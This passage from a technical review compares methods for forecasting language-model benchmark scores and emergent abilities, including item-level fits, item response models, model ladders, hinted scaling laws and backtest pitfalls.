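The straight line does not fit every task. Hu and colleagues also tested eight "unnatural in-context learning" tasks, in which the model must pick up an odd pattern from a few examples. On five, performance improved faster and faster relative to the line, which they call accelerated emergence. They fitted these curves but did not try to forecast them. On the other three, one or two of the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts, which left too few points to judge.

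Their explanation is that a network may contain several circuits, or internal mechanisms, that can each solve the task. If the best circuit determines the success rate, a circuit that is useless in small models can become the best one in large models, which bends the curve upwards. They also prove that the curve bends downwards for a task with several steps that each follow the straight-line law, because the slowest-improving step eventually limits the success rate. The two-circuit formula fits the data more closely than the straight line, but it has four parameters instead of two. They call their validation of the hypothesis superficial.

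An ordinary spread of difficulty can produce the same bend. Suppose that every item follows exp(−c_j S^(−α)) with the same α, and that the c_j have an exponential distribution with mean μ. The average over items is then

∫ (1/μ) exp(−c/μ) exp(−cS^(−α)) dc = 1 / (1 + μS^(−α))

which is an ordinary logistic curve in log S. The table follows it over equal steps in log model size and compares it with the straight-line forecast through the two smallest models.

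| μS^(−α) | Actual average | Task-level forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.10% | fitted |
| 100 | 0.99% | fitted |
| 10 | 9.1% | 4.6% |
| 1 | 50% | 13% |

The forecast is far too low, although no item accelerates. Fitting each item separately would give the right answer, and so would fitting a plain sigmoid to the average. The error therefore comes from fitting the average of many items with a curve that suits single items.

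Hu and colleagues used only task-level fits here because each task tests one skill, so they expected its 20 questions to vary little in difficulty. If the questions vary more than expected, some of the acceleration may come from averaging. They could check this by fitting each question separately. On HumanEval, by contrast, the task-level forecasts were too high, which can happen when easy items approach 100% while hard ones remain near zero.

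A real change of mechanism would be a more serious problem because item-level fits would fail too. If the circuit that will eventually solve an item has no measurable effect in small models, the item's early successes come from a different circuit. Hu and colleagues warn that a stronger, unknown circuit could raise performance above any curve fitted to the early stage.

### A forecast registered in advance

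The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the most demanding test of this family of curves. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's performance on HumanEval from models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. It registered the predictions before training finished and used only information available before training began.

OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest of HumanEval's 164 problems and sorted the rest into six difficulty buckets according to the smaller models' performance. Each bucket has about 25 problems if they are equal in size. OpenAI then assumed that the average of −ln(pass rate) over a set of problems falls as a power of compute, αC^(−k).

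Averaging logarithms avoids the distortion in the previous example. If every problem's −ln(pass rate) falls with the same exponent k, their average also falls with exponent k, however much the problems differ in difficulty. Fitting buckets separately then doesn't change the forecast, but it helps if the exponents differ. Suppose that two equal groups start at a pass rate of 14%, with exponents of 0.1 and 0.3. After a thousandfold increase in compute, a single power law that matches the initial trend forecasts a geometric mean pass rate of 61%, while separate fits correctly forecast 53%.

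The report plots the third-easiest bucket, where the forecast was very accurate. It describes the forecasts for four other buckets as almost as good and names the easiest bucket, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted, as the main exception. It gives no error values and doesn't compare these forecasts with a single curve for all the problems, so the result can't show whether using buckets improved the predictions.

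OpenAI doesn't explain the miss. One possible cause is that its formula has the pass rate approach 100% as compute grows, with no lower ceiling to allow for faulty tests or ambiguous problems. These would show up first in the easiest bucket, and the logarithm magnifies their effect. If GPT-4 solved 24 of 25 problems every time but the last only 1% of the time, the geometric mean would be 83%. Chance in how the problems were sorted may also have contributed.

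The forecast also does not give a benchmark score. Two problems with pass rates of 50% have the same average logarithm as two with pass rates of 100% and 25%, but the first pair averages 50% and the second 62.5%. To forecast the HumanEval score, OpenAI would have needed the spread of pass rates within each bucket and some prediction for the 15 excluded problems. It excluded those problems because very low pass rates are difficult or impossible to estimate, but they are also the most relevant to emergence.

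### A curve borrowed from other models

Fitting each item separately means estimating two numbers per item from a handful of models. With an item response model, a forecaster can instead estimate each item's difficulty z_j and discrimination d_j once, from many models, and then reuse them. If ability θ is a log C + b and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the logistic function, the forecast that Truong and colleagues make is

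(1/N) Σ σ(d_j(a log C + b − z_j))

Item j reaches 50% at log C = (z_j − b)/a. Two items whose difficulties differ by 1 therefore reach 50% at values of log C that are 1/a apart. The items reach 50% in the same order in every model family, though a and b differ between families.

A forecaster with a new family of models has to estimate only a and b, because every z_j and d_j has already been estimated from earlier models. With the items' properties fixed, the average score is a single curve in θ, and a new family only shifts and stretches that curve along the compute axis. The method is therefore closer to an aggregate fit than it first appears, since an ordinary sigmoid with a fixed floor and ceiling can also only be shifted and stretched. Unlike the sigmoid, the item-based curve can have a plateau or a long tail if earlier models showed one.

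Knowing the items also reduces the testing needed, because a few well-chosen questions are enough to estimate θ precisely. Truong's group emphasise this advantage and prefer Beta-IRT, which fits the probability that a model gives to the correct choice, to Binary-IRT, which fits only right and wrong answers. In a simulation with 100 questions of equal discrimination, Beta-IRT recovered the difficulties almost perfectly from two models, while Binary-IRT needed at least 64 models for similar accuracy. Real calibration will be harder, because the simulation assumed that the item response model was true and that the probabilities had errors of only about one point.

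The main experiment uses DataDecide, a public suite of small language models trained on 25 different mixtures of text. The models come in 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. Truong and colleagues take 6,612 checkpoints and their results on 37,682 questions from ten multiple-choice benchmarks. They calibrate the items on five mixtures, then use 50 questions per benchmark to estimate the abilities of models trained on the other 20. From the smaller of these models, they extrapolate to the 1-billion-parameter size, and they average the results over five random choices of calibration mixtures. (The abstract puts the saving in questions at 99.9%. Fifty on each of ten benchmarks makes 500, which is a saving of 98.7%.)

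The main score is the share of mixture pairs that the forecast ranks correctly. With 20 mixtures there are 190 pairs, and random guessing would get about half right. The score suits a developer choosing training data, but it measures neither level error nor timing error. A forecast that is 20 points too high for every mixture can score 100%, while a forecast that is within a point for every mixture can score little better than chance if the mixtures finish within a point of each other. Beta-IRT forecasts the probability of the correct choice, but the true ranking uses accuracy, so the difference between the two would not be a meaningful level error.

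On ARC Challenge, ARC Easy (two sets of school science questions) and MMLU, Beta-IRT tied with an aggregate fit to the probability of the correct choice. Both beat all the methods based on right and wrong answers, so the advantage on these benchmarks came from the continuous metric, and item-level structure did not improve the ranking. This aggregate fit is close to the control missing from Wu and Lo's study. On CommonsenseQA, OpenBookQA, PIQA and SocialIQA, Beta-IRT also beat the aggregate fit, which is some of the best evidence for item-level structure in this literature.

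Even there, the two methods differ in more than their use of item-level data. The aggregate fit, which predicts scores via loss, estimates seven parameters for each mixture and benchmark. Beta-IRT estimates two and takes the rest from the five calibration mixtures. A fairer baseline would average the benchmark scores of those five mixtures into one reference curve, then shift and stretch it for each new mixture. If this baseline predicted as well as Beta-IRT, the gain would come from using information from other models rather than from modeling individual items.

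Beta-IRT showed no predictive trend on BoolQ, HellaSwag and WinoGrande. Truong and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety among the items. The standard deviation of item difficulty is 0.19 on BoolQ, compared with 0.55 on ARC Challenge. But a lack of variety can't be the whole explanation. In the standard model, the information an item gives about ability is proportional to d²P(1 − P), where d is the item's discrimination and P is the probability of success. A hundred identical items at the right difficulty are therefore more informative than a hundred items with the same discrimination but scattered difficulties. A test gives little information when its items discriminate weakly or are far too easy or too hard.

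### What the calibration had already seen

For a forecast of emergence, it matters which models supplied the item difficulties. Truong and colleagues build their calibration data from checkpoints of all sizes up to and including 1 billion parameters, and they don't mention removing the largest ones. The difficulties therefore appear to come partly from models of the target size that were trained on other data mixtures.

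If every model below 1 billion parameters fails an item and most 1-billion-parameter models solve it, a forecaster who calibrates on all sizes knows the item's difficulty and can predict when a model trained on a new mixture will solve it. A forecaster with only the smaller models would know that the item is hard but not how hard. The experiment therefore tests whether difficulties carry over from one training mixture to another, but not whether they can be estimated before any model of the target size exists.

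As with the anchor model in the 70B forecast, this is legitimate at a size that others have already trained, but not for the first model at a new scale. The paper acknowledges that, unlike power laws that extrapolate to unseen compute, the method "requires pre-calibrated item difficulties from prior model responses", and it presents the method as a complement to ordinary scaling laws.

Truong's group also split each benchmark into easy and hard halves, estimated each checkpoint's ability from the easy half, and predicted its results on the hard half with low error. This resembles extrapolation to harder material, but the hard items' difficulties again came from calibration, so the prediction did not require predicting when accuracy on them would rise. The group also reports a correlation of 0.99 between abilities on ARC Easy and ARC Challenge. That is unsurprising because the checkpoints'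 sizes differ by a factor of 250, and almost any two tests on which scores improve with scale will correlate. The result does support the assumption that one ability number is enough, at least within this range of sizes.

The missing test requires no new model training. Someone could recalibrate the items using only checkpoints of up to, say, 300 million parameters, then forecast the accuracies of the 1-billion-parameter models in percentage points. Comparing the errors with those from the full calibration would show how much the forecasts depend on including models of the target size in the calibration.

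### Keeping detail in the loss instead

Averaging the loss over tokens discards information, as does averaging benchmark scores over items. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026; a different Hu) still predict overall benchmark accuracy, but they use the probabilities of individual tokens instead of the average loss. Their forecaster, NeuNeu, is a small neural network trained on the accuracy curves of 144 DataDecide training runs. For a new run, it uses the accuracies from the first 20% of training and the model's probabilities for each of 256,000 tokens of ordinary text to predict benchmark accuracy over the rest of the run.

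Across 66 tasks, NeuNeu's mean absolute error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for logistic curves that convert average loss to accuracy. NeuNeu ranked pairs of training runs correctly 76.6% of the time, against 63.7% for the logistic curves. The logistic curves had the advantage of using the true future loss, which a real forecaster would have to predict, but they lacked the run's early accuracies, which NeuNeu used.

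Most of the improvement came from fitting a flexible curve and using the run's own early results. A version of the network that saw only past accuracies achieved about 90% of the reduction in error. Adding the token-level losses supplied the other 10%, or about 0.16 points. Adding the average loss instead brought no benefit over accuracies alone, so the token-level detail does carry a little useful information.

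NeuNeu predicts the later part of a model's training from the earlier part of the same run, rather than predicting a large model's results from small models. The forecast covers a fivefold increase in compute, or 0.7 orders of magnitude. Hu, Pan and colleagues tested it on models of up to 12 billion parameters, well beyond the sizes in its training data, but always gave it the first fifth of each run. Their trivial baseline, which predicts each task's average accuracy in the training data, is easier to beat than a "no change" forecast would be.

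The results still raise the standard for item-level methods, because NeuNeu beats the usual logistic fit without using data on individual items. They also cast doubt on the idea that HellaSwag is too noisy to forecast. NeuNeu's error on HellaSwag was half a point, the lowest among the ten standard benchmarks that the paper lists separately, which are the same ten used in Truong's experiment. Predicting accuracy is a different test from predicting rankings, but HellaSwag accuracy could not be predicted this closely if it were all noise.

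### Predicting items and predicting averages

In *PredictaBoard*, Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) measured how well simple methods can predict a language model's success on individual questions. They collected the results of 41 models on 11,383 MMLU-Pro questions and trained "assessors" to predict, from a question's text alone, whether a given model would answer it correctly. Four ways of representing the text and three kinds of classifier gave 12 assessors for each model, or 492 model-assessor pairs.

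Most assessors did little better than chance. The score is the probability that an assessor rates a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best assessor scored about 0.7. The assessors did worse on BIG-Bench Hard, a benchmark they hadn't trained on.

Even so, a forecast of the average can be accurate. For a model that gets 60% of questions right, an assessor that gives every question a 60% chance predicts the benchmark score exactly, but provides no information about which questions the model will get right. An assessor could also rank the questions perfectly by difficulty and still overestimate the average by 20 points, if its probabilities were all too high.

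PredictaBoard's assessors also have a harder task than the forecasters in this section, because they must predict performance on questions for which they have no earlier results. PassUntil and item response models use the results of smaller or earlier models on the same items. The assessors' weak scores are therefore no reason to expect single-item curves to fail. The scores show that the wording of a question is a poor substitute for earlier results, which matters for items that no existing model can solve.

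PassUntil's forecast of 5.987% was close to the actual score of 5.990%, but large errors on individual problems could have cancelled out. Such errors might not cancel when extrapolating further. Publishing the error for each item, or for each difficulty group as OpenAI partly did, would show whether the average forecast was accurate because the individual curves were.

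## How error depends on the extrapolation distance

How quickly forecast error grows with distance depends on how distance is measured, and training compute is only one possible measure. One group forecast a score on the MMLU questions to within a point from models with about 80 times less compute. When the same questions came in a different format, the group found no trend to extrapolate, even in models with only six or seven times less compute than the level at which scores rose.

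### Four kinds of distance

So far, extrapolation distance has meant the compute gap between the largest fitted model and the target, which was 27-fold in Xu's 70-billion-parameter forecast. A forecaster also needs the distance from the largest fitted model to the emergence point. This second distance is negative if the score has already begun to climb, as it had for most of the items that counted in Xu's test.

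Distance in kind includes any other differences between the fitted models and the target, such as architecture, training text and training recipe. It was close to zero in Xu's main test and larger in the group's mixture-of-experts test.

When nobody outside a company knows how much compute a model used, forecasters measure the extrapolation distance in calendar time instead. Pimpale and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used in large training runs doubles about every nine months. At that rate, compute grows about 2.5-fold in a year, and a 27-fold increase takes about three and a half years. Training methods also improve over that period, so a forecast over time always extrapolates to models that differ in how they were trained as well as in compute.

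An average error can be misleading because forecast error can depend on both the distance to the target and the distance to the emergence point. Suppose a benchmark follows a logistic curve with slope 3, a floor of zero and a ceiling of 100%. The forecaster has the largest fitted model's score exactly right but overestimates the slope by 20%. If the true midpoint lies D factors of ten above that model, the forecast puts it D/1.2 factors of ten above. The timing error is therefore D/6, regardless of the distance to the target. The table gives the level error in percentage points.

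| Target's distance (factors of ten) | Midpoint 0.5 away | Midpoint 1 away | Midpoint 2 away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 4.9 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 7.3 | 14.6 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 3.3 | 26.9 |
| 3 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 3.9 |

When the midpoint is a hundredfold increase in compute away, the forecast is off by 27 points at that distance but only 4 points at a thousandfold increase. The timing error grows with the distance to the midpoint, from a factor of 1.2 in compute to a factor of 2.2. It would grow faster in practice, because a forecaster whose models all score near the floor will usually know the slope less precisely than assumed here.

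### When small models have already begun to improve

Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, tested a long extrapolation on tasks where small models already beat guessing. They trained a ladder of 16 models, using four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters and four amounts of text for each size. From these they forecast the accuracy of two larger models trained on the same mix of text: a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 4 trillion tokens and a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 5 trillion.

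The paper emphasises that the whole ladder used less than 1% of the compute of the two targets combined. The distance from the largest single run is a better guide to the difficulty of the forecast. By the 6ND rule, that run used 2.0 × 10^21 FLOP, so the targets used about 80 and 200 times as much compute, or 1.9 and 2.3 orders of magnitude more.

The forecast has two steps, both fitted separately for each task. A first curve predicts the loss on the correct answers from the number of parameters N and tokens D,

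L(N, D) = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

and a sigmoid then converts loss to accuracy. Keeping N and D apart matters here, because the 7B target had far more text per parameter than any ladder model, and a formula in compute alone can't register that difference. The table gives the absolute errors in percentage points.

| Task | 7B target (80×) | 13B target (200×) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| PIQA | 0.8 | 0.9 |
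| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Social IQa | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| OpenBookQA | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| ARC-Easy | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 10.4 | 11.1 |
| Mean | 3.8 | 4.2 |

Error varies much more between tasks than between extrapolation distances. According to the fitted curves, the largest ladder model scores roughly 39% on MMLU and 42% on ARC-Challenge. A forecast of no change from those scores would miss the 7B target by about 10 points on MMLU and 20 on ARC-Challenge. The ladder's predictions removed nearly all of that error on MMLU and about half of it on ARC-Challenge.

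Shrinking the ladder shows the effect of distance more directly. When the ladder runs totalled 3.2% of the 7B target's compute, the relative error on MMLU was 1.3%. When they totalled 0.1%, the error was about 12%, or 6 points. On the two ARC tasks the error fell slightly with the smaller ladder, which Bhagia and colleagues attribute to noise. The choice of formula mattered more than the size of the ladder. When they predicted accuracy directly from N and D, without the intermediate loss, the average error exceeded 30 points on both targets.

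They also propose using the variation in a ladder model's loss over its last ten checkpoints as a warning sign that a task is unpredictable. Across ten tasks, this variation had a correlation of 0.82 with the error in the second step. Most of that correlation comes from one task, WinoGrande, which they had left out of the main eight. Without it, the correlation is about 0.33. The correlation with the error of the complete forecast is about 0.32, even with WinoGrande included. Checkpoint noise is worth reporting, but it seems a weak guide to which forecasts will fail.

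All these results use a format in which the evaluator measures the model's loss on each option separately, as a continuation of the question, and takes the option with the lowest loss as the answer. In the ordinary multiple-choice format, where the model is given all the options together and names a letter, small models guess at random. Bhagia's group found that accuracy in this ordinary format rose rapidly after about 70,000 training steps in the 7B model and about 20,000 in the 13B model. Given their batch sizes, the two models had used almost the same compute by then, 1.2 × 10^22 and 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP.

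The rise therefore began at only six or seven times the scale of the largest ladder run, yet that run contained no usable signal in this format. Forecasting multiple-choice accuracy on MMLU required checkpoints from the target models' own training, up to about half of the 7B run and a quarter of the 13B run. With these checkpoints, the error was 0.3 points for the 7B model, over an extrapolation of about two times, and 0.4 points for the 13B model, over about four times. Forecasting from six or seven times below the rise was therefore harder than forecasting 200 times beyond the last model on a curve that was already rising.

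### Why single tasks have larger errors than averages

Forecasts of single tasks tend to have larger errors than a forecast of the benchmark average, partly as a matter of arithmetic. If e_i is the signed error on task i out of n tasks, then

|(1/n) Σ e_i| ≤ (1/n) Σ |e_i|

The left side is the error in the forecast of the average, and the right side is the average absolute error of the individual task forecasts. They are equal only if every task forecast is off in the same direction. For the 7B target, the right side is 3.8 points. The forecasts for the two ARC tasks were both too low, by 18.4 points in total, and the absolute errors on the other six tasks add up to 12.1 points. The forecast for the eight-task average was therefore off by between 0.8 and 3.8 points, depending on the direction of those six errors.

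Sampling noise adds to the gap. OpenBookQA has 500 questions, so a score near 50% has a standard error of 2.2 points, compared with 0.4 points for MMLU, which has 14,000 questions. Single tasks also tend to rise more steeply than their average, which makes their level errors larger.

None of this counts against item-level decomposition. A fair test compares the error of the combined forecast with the error of a single curve fitted to the average, and an average error over tasks does not measure that difference.

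### Forecasting across model families

Some developers train better models than others with the same compute, so compute is a poor scale for comparing models across developers. According to Ruan and colleagues, Owen (2024) fitted scaling curves in compute to public models from different families despite this problem. Pimpale's group use a partial correction from Owen, replacing each model's compute with the smallest amount that would have achieved the same loss. This makes small models with very long training more comparable to the rest.

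Ruan's group drop compute as the input altogether. They took the scores of 77 models from 21 families on eight standard benchmarks and looked for the few combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models. One such component explains nearly 80% of the variation and three explain about 97%. A model's position on the three components is its capability vector S, and the forecast for a new task is a sigmoid of a weighted sum of its entries. Within a family f, they found that capability rises in a straight line with log compute,

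S ≈ θ_f log C + ν_f

so families differ only in θ_f and ν_f. If that holds, most of the distance in kind disappears once capability replaces compute.

They tested this on four BIG-Bench tasks from the 2022 list of emergent abilities: three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words and Persian question-answering. The models used for fitting mostly did poorly on these tasks, and curves based on capabilities predicted the held-out models' performance with much lower squared error than curves based on training compute. The group reported that its forecasts registered in May 2024 also held up on 20 models collected by that September. One of these was the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which has 58 times as many parameters as the largest Llama-2 model used for fitting.

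However, the comparison gives the capability method an important advantage, because its input is the target model's own scores on the eight benchmarks, which nobody has until the model exists. As Pimpale and colleagues point out, a forecaster has to evaluate a new model family before using the method on it. The registered curves passed a real test of the step from general capability to a particular task, but that test did not cover the step from compute to capability, which a forecaster needs before the next model exists. The group also say that they could often locate a transition from models "only slightly above random", so the distance to the emergence point was probably short or slightly negative.

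Ye and colleagues measured how the error grows as the withheld results become less like the known ones. Their neural network predicts a score from the model family, model size, task and number of worked examples in the prompt.

| Withheld results | Root mean square error (points) |
|---|---|
| A random tenth | 5.0 |
| Everything for a given model on a given task | 6.2 |
| Everything for a given family on a given task | 7.4 |
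| A block of families on a block of tasks | 8.4 |
| The largest GPT-3 model | 13.1 |
| The largest PaLM model | 27.1 |

The last two rows are the only extrapolations to larger models, and their predictions are far less accurate than the rest. PaLM came in three sizes, and the largest has nearly nine times as many parameters as the next. For the largest, the predictor explained only 15% of the variance, even though its training data included large models from other families.

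Using a small share of the target model's results reduced the error considerably. When Ye's group trained on a tenth of the large PaLM's results, the error on the rest fell to 16.7 points. When they used that tenth only to choose the network's settings and training time, the error fell to 19.2 points, a reduction of nearly a third with no target results in the training data. A backtest can therefore understate forecasting error if researchers tuned the method while looking at the held-out models.

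In the split that withholds a model family's results on a task, Ye's group describe overestimation as a common error and found several cases where the network predicted a jump that never came. They picked these examples for their low share of explained variance, which favours tasks with flat scores, so the examples don't show how often such false alarms occur.

Even within one family, small models can be less well tuned than large ones. In *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026), random training settings came close to the best achievable loss 7.9% of the time for models with 4 million parameters and 28.1% of the time for those with 134 million. If developers do the same modest search at every size, the small models will fall further short of their best, so improvement with scale will look faster than it is and the extrapolation will be too optimistic. Lourie and colleagues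 could see no scaling law when they tried 4 settings per size, and they needed 256 for an accurate one.

They forecast loss, not benchmark accuracy. They cite earlier evidence that models with equal loss have equal capabilities if they were trained on the same text. This supports using loss as the horizontal axis when comparing models of different sizes and architectures, but not models from companies that use different data.

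### Finding a signal below the rise

If unaided models are all at the floor, a forecaster can make the task easier for them and watch how the emergence point moves. Snell and colleagues do this by finetuning, which means training a finished model a little further on examples of the task. Finetuned models begin to improve at a higher loss, that is, at a weaker stage of pretraining, and more examples move the elbow further. They describe the elbow's position after training on D examples as

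E(D) = k (log D)^α + C

and extrapolate the curve down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt. The result is their forecast for models without finetuning.

The researchers fitted the curve to checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion. All four forecasts had errors within 0.1 nats, their threshold for success. They then removed the later 3B checkpoints until the forecasts failed. The first model past the emergence point used 4.3 times as much compute as the last usable checkpoint on MMLU, 3.9 times on GSM8K, 2.3 times on CoLA (a test of whether sentences are grammatical) and 1.9 times on CommonsenseQA. They contrast these ratios with OpenAI's GPT-4 forecast, which extrapolated across a thousandfold increase in compute but concerned an ability that had already begun to emerge.

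These distances reflect the most favourable reading of the results. On GSM8K, a failed forecast lies between two successful ones, and the 3.9 figure is based on the earlier success. Three of the 3B checkpoints on that task were also slightly past the emergence point, though the method still worked without them.

The threshold is fairly generous too. In a separate forecast for a hard programming benchmark, the paper equates a loss 0.15 nats below that of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 with a model of about 325 billion parameters. If loss falls steadily with the logarithm of size over that range, 0.1 nats corresponds to nearly a threefold increase in parameters. The factor is probably smaller for 3B models, but it may not be small compared with a reach of two to four times. The main experiments compare the method only with variants of itself. A baseline that always put the elbow just above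 the last fitted checkpoint would show how much the finetuning runs contribute.

Hints reach much further in the one case where the data are good. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, give models part of a worked solution and vary how much. They either show the beginning of the solution (truncation) or show all of it with some of the words hidden (masking). In a third version, logit mixing, a stronger "teacher" model that has read the solution influences the choice of each next word. With C the log of compute and H the hint level, they fit one law to all the scores:

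score = max(F, L + (A − L) · σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

F is a floor, L and A are the lower and upper limits of the curve, and σ is the logistic function. Above the floor, increasing the hint by one unit has the same effect as multiplying compute by 10^(β₂/β₁). If β₂/β₁ were 3, a model with 10^20 FLOP and a hint of 1 would get the same score as a model with 10^23 FLOP and no hint. Small models can therefore provide data on the upper part of the curve, and the forecaster calculates the unaided score by setting H to zero.

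The main data are scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from Delphi, a public series of models at twelve compute levels from 3 × 10^18 to 10^23 FLOP. Without help, the models score near zero until about 10^22 FLOP. When they are shown half the words of the solution, every model from 9 × 10^18 FLOP upward scores above 7%, so this hint lowered the compute at which scores start to rise by a factor of roughly a thousand.

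When fitted to models trained with at most 10^20 FLOP, the hinted logit-mixing law predicted the 10^23 FLOP model's score of 25.9% to within 3 points. An ordinary sigmoid fitted to the same models' unaided scores was 13 points too low, and including models up to 10^22 FLOP only reduced the error to 12 points. A forecast of no change would have been about 24 points too low. Across nine choices of compute cutoff for the fitted models, the hinted law had a mean error of 3.3 points and a maximum error of 6.6.

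Three conditions limit that result. First, the mean error was 10.2 points when van Adrichem and colleagues used one training run per compute level instead of averaging up to three, so the low error depended on repeated training as well as on hints. Second, the teacher was an outside model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the forecasts were poor when they took teachers from within other model families. Third, the baseline is a two-parameter sigmoid from 0 to 100%, whereas the hinted law also has a floor and adjustable limits, so the two differ in form as well as in data.

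Masking and truncation need no teacher. When extrapolating more than tenfold on Delphi, one method forecast too low and the other too high, but the average of their forecasts did well. Across Delphi and four families of chat models, the median error was 4.3 points with hints and 21 with the sigmoid, on combinations of family and benchmark where some models scored zero unaided and others did not. For one combination, the sigmoid predicted nearly 100% for a model that scored 12%. A control that gave models the right answer some of the time forecast less well than the hints, so partial solutions provide information beyond raising scores.

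The hinted law is still an aggregate fit, because it uses the average score over all items at each hint level. The longest successful extrapolation from below an emergence point among these studies therefore did not use item-level structure in the usual sense. Hints vary the help given on the same questions, so the method does not need to sort questions by the models' own scores, as difficulty grouping does. Nobody has yet fitted separate hinted curves to easy and hard items to see whether that would help.

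### From earlier to later frontier models

Forecasts over calendar time must extrapolate across all of these distances at once. Pimpale and colleagues backtested six methods on successive batches of models, scoring only those at the frontier (the best so far). With release date as the input, the root mean square error was 12.5 points when the method predicted the benchmark score directly. It was 9.5 when the method first predicted the model's rating in Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two answers, and 8.2 when it first predicted a general capability score. With compute as the input, the errors were 11.9, 19.7 and 10.5, in the same order. Each batch has few frontier models, so the ranking of the methods is somewhat uncertain.

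They then forecast agent benchmark scores for January 2026 from data available in early 2025. Agents are models that use tools over many steps. The software around the model, called the scaffold, determines which tools it has and how often it can retry. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, they forecast a success rate of 54% with a simple scaffold and 87% with the best public ones. On Cybench, a set of security challenges, the corresponding forecasts were 55% and 66%.

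The gap between the two SWE-bench forecasts is larger than most of the errors in this section. It reflects an existing difference between scaffolds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems with the simple scaffold and 62.2% with the best public one. A curve fitted to leaderboard scores doesn't separate improvements in models from improvements in scaffolds. An item-level fit would have the same trouble, because a new scaffold may make some problems solvable and leave others unchanged, which changes the order of difficulty that the method relies on.

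Because training compute was undisclosed, Pimpale's group used release dates for the agent forecasts, but release dates don't separate large models from small ones released in the same month. The group also notes that its method ignores the extra computation newer models use while answering, which may make the forecasts too low.

Every method in their backtest fits benchmark averages, so it can't show whether items would have helped. The time horizon published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, comes closer to a decomposition. It orders tasks by how long they take a skilled person and finds the length h at which a model succeeds half the time. In its simplest form, the chance of success on a task of length t is

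1 / (1 + exp(−b(ln h − ln t)))

With b = 1, a model succeeds on 80% of tasks a quarter as long as its horizon and on 20% of tasks four times as long. This has the form of an item response model in which every item has the same discrimination and human working time determines difficulty. The difficulties are therefore known before any model of the target size exists, which removes the main form of leakage in Truong's experiment. But the forecaster has to assume that tasks that take people equally long are about equally hard for models. Forecasting h itself is still an aggregate problem, because it means fitting a trend to one number per model.

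The estimate also depends on having tasks about as long as the horizon. If only ten such tasks remain and a model's true success rate on them is 50%, the measured rate has a standard error of 16 points, not counting uncertainty about the trend. New tasks are expensive because a skilled person has to complete each one to time it. Repeated attempts can also be expensive. Van Adrichem's group estimated that one attempt by a frontier model at the UK AI Security Institute's cyber range costs roughly $3,000 to $5,000. Xu's group collected 100 answers per item, and that many attempts at the cyber range would cost $300,000 to $500,000.

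### The errors side by side

The table lists these results with those from the two earlier studies that measured item-level and aggregate errors on the same target. Rows with the same letter use the same benchmarks and error measure, so they can be compared directly, but rows with different letters can be compared only in rough magnitude. The table omits Ruan's forecasts because they start from the target's own scores, and Wu and Lo's because their paper gives no error values.

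| Study and target | Compute beyond the largest fitted model | Position of the fitted models | Unit of fit | Error | Comparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2.4B | 2.6× | Foot of the curve | Whole task | 12% of the score | a |
| Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2.4B | 2.6× | Foot of the curve | Single items, with loss | 6% of the score | a |
| Xu and colleagues, 70B, no anchor | 27× | Mostly past the start of the rise | Whole benchmark | 3.1 points | b |
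| Xu and colleagues, 70B, no anchor | 27× | Mostly past the start of the rise | Clusters of items | 2.65 points | b |
| Bhagia and colleagues, 7B | 80× | Past the start of the rise | Whole task, through loss | 3.8 points | c |
| Bhagia and colleagues, 13B | 200× | Past the start of the rise | Whole task, through loss | 4.2 points | c |
| van Adrichem and colleagues, Delphi | 1,000× | Below the rise | Whole benchmark | 13 points | d |
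| van Adrichem and colleagues, Delphi | 1,000× | Below the rise | Whole benchmark, with hints | Under 3 points | d |
| Ye and colleagues, largest PaLM | About 9× in parameters | Mixed | Single tasks, pooled | 27 points (root mean square) | |
| Pimpale and colleagues, later frontier models | One batch by date | Mixed | Whole benchmark | 8 points (root mean square) | |
| Snell and colleagues, MMLU | 4.3× to the first model past emergence | Below the rise | Whole benchmark, with finetuning | Within 0.1 nats | |

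Only the pairs marked a and b compare item-level with aggregate fits. The error reduction falls from half at 2.6 times to about a seventh at 27 times, but this doesn't establish a trend with distance, because the pairs also differ in benchmarks, formulas and error measures. To measure a trend, researchers would have to use a single series of models and a single target, lower the cut point step by step, and run both kinds of forecast at each step. Xu's eight small models and Delphi's twelve compute levels would both allow this.

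## How the choice of cases and settings can decide the winner

Anyone who runs a backtest has to choose benchmarks, a cut point, a formula and an error measure. When two methods are about equally good, these choices can decide which one appears to win.

Selective reporting means publishing the comparisons that favour a conclusion and leaving out the rest. It can happen without bad intent. A researcher who gets a poor forecast may reasonably suspect the cut point, try another, and stop once the forecast looks sensible. If ten groups each run one honest backtest and only those with a striking result write it up, the published record is still selective.

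Leakage can ruin a single backtest, whereas selective reporting can mislead even if every forecast is free of leakage. (The two overlap when a researcher picks a setting after looking at the held-out scores.)

Ordinary overfitting, where a curve follows the noise in the fitted data, is easier to catch than selective reporting because held-out data expose it. *Saturating Scaling Laws for Equational Discovery* (2026) gives an example from toy systems that aren't language models. A curve that levels off fitted the observed data better than a plain power law, even after a penalty for its extra parameter, but its error on held-out data was 1.8 to 22 times the power law's across all five runs. A held-out test doesn't protect against selective reporting in the same way, because the selection is based on the held-out scores.

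### How large an advantage selection can create

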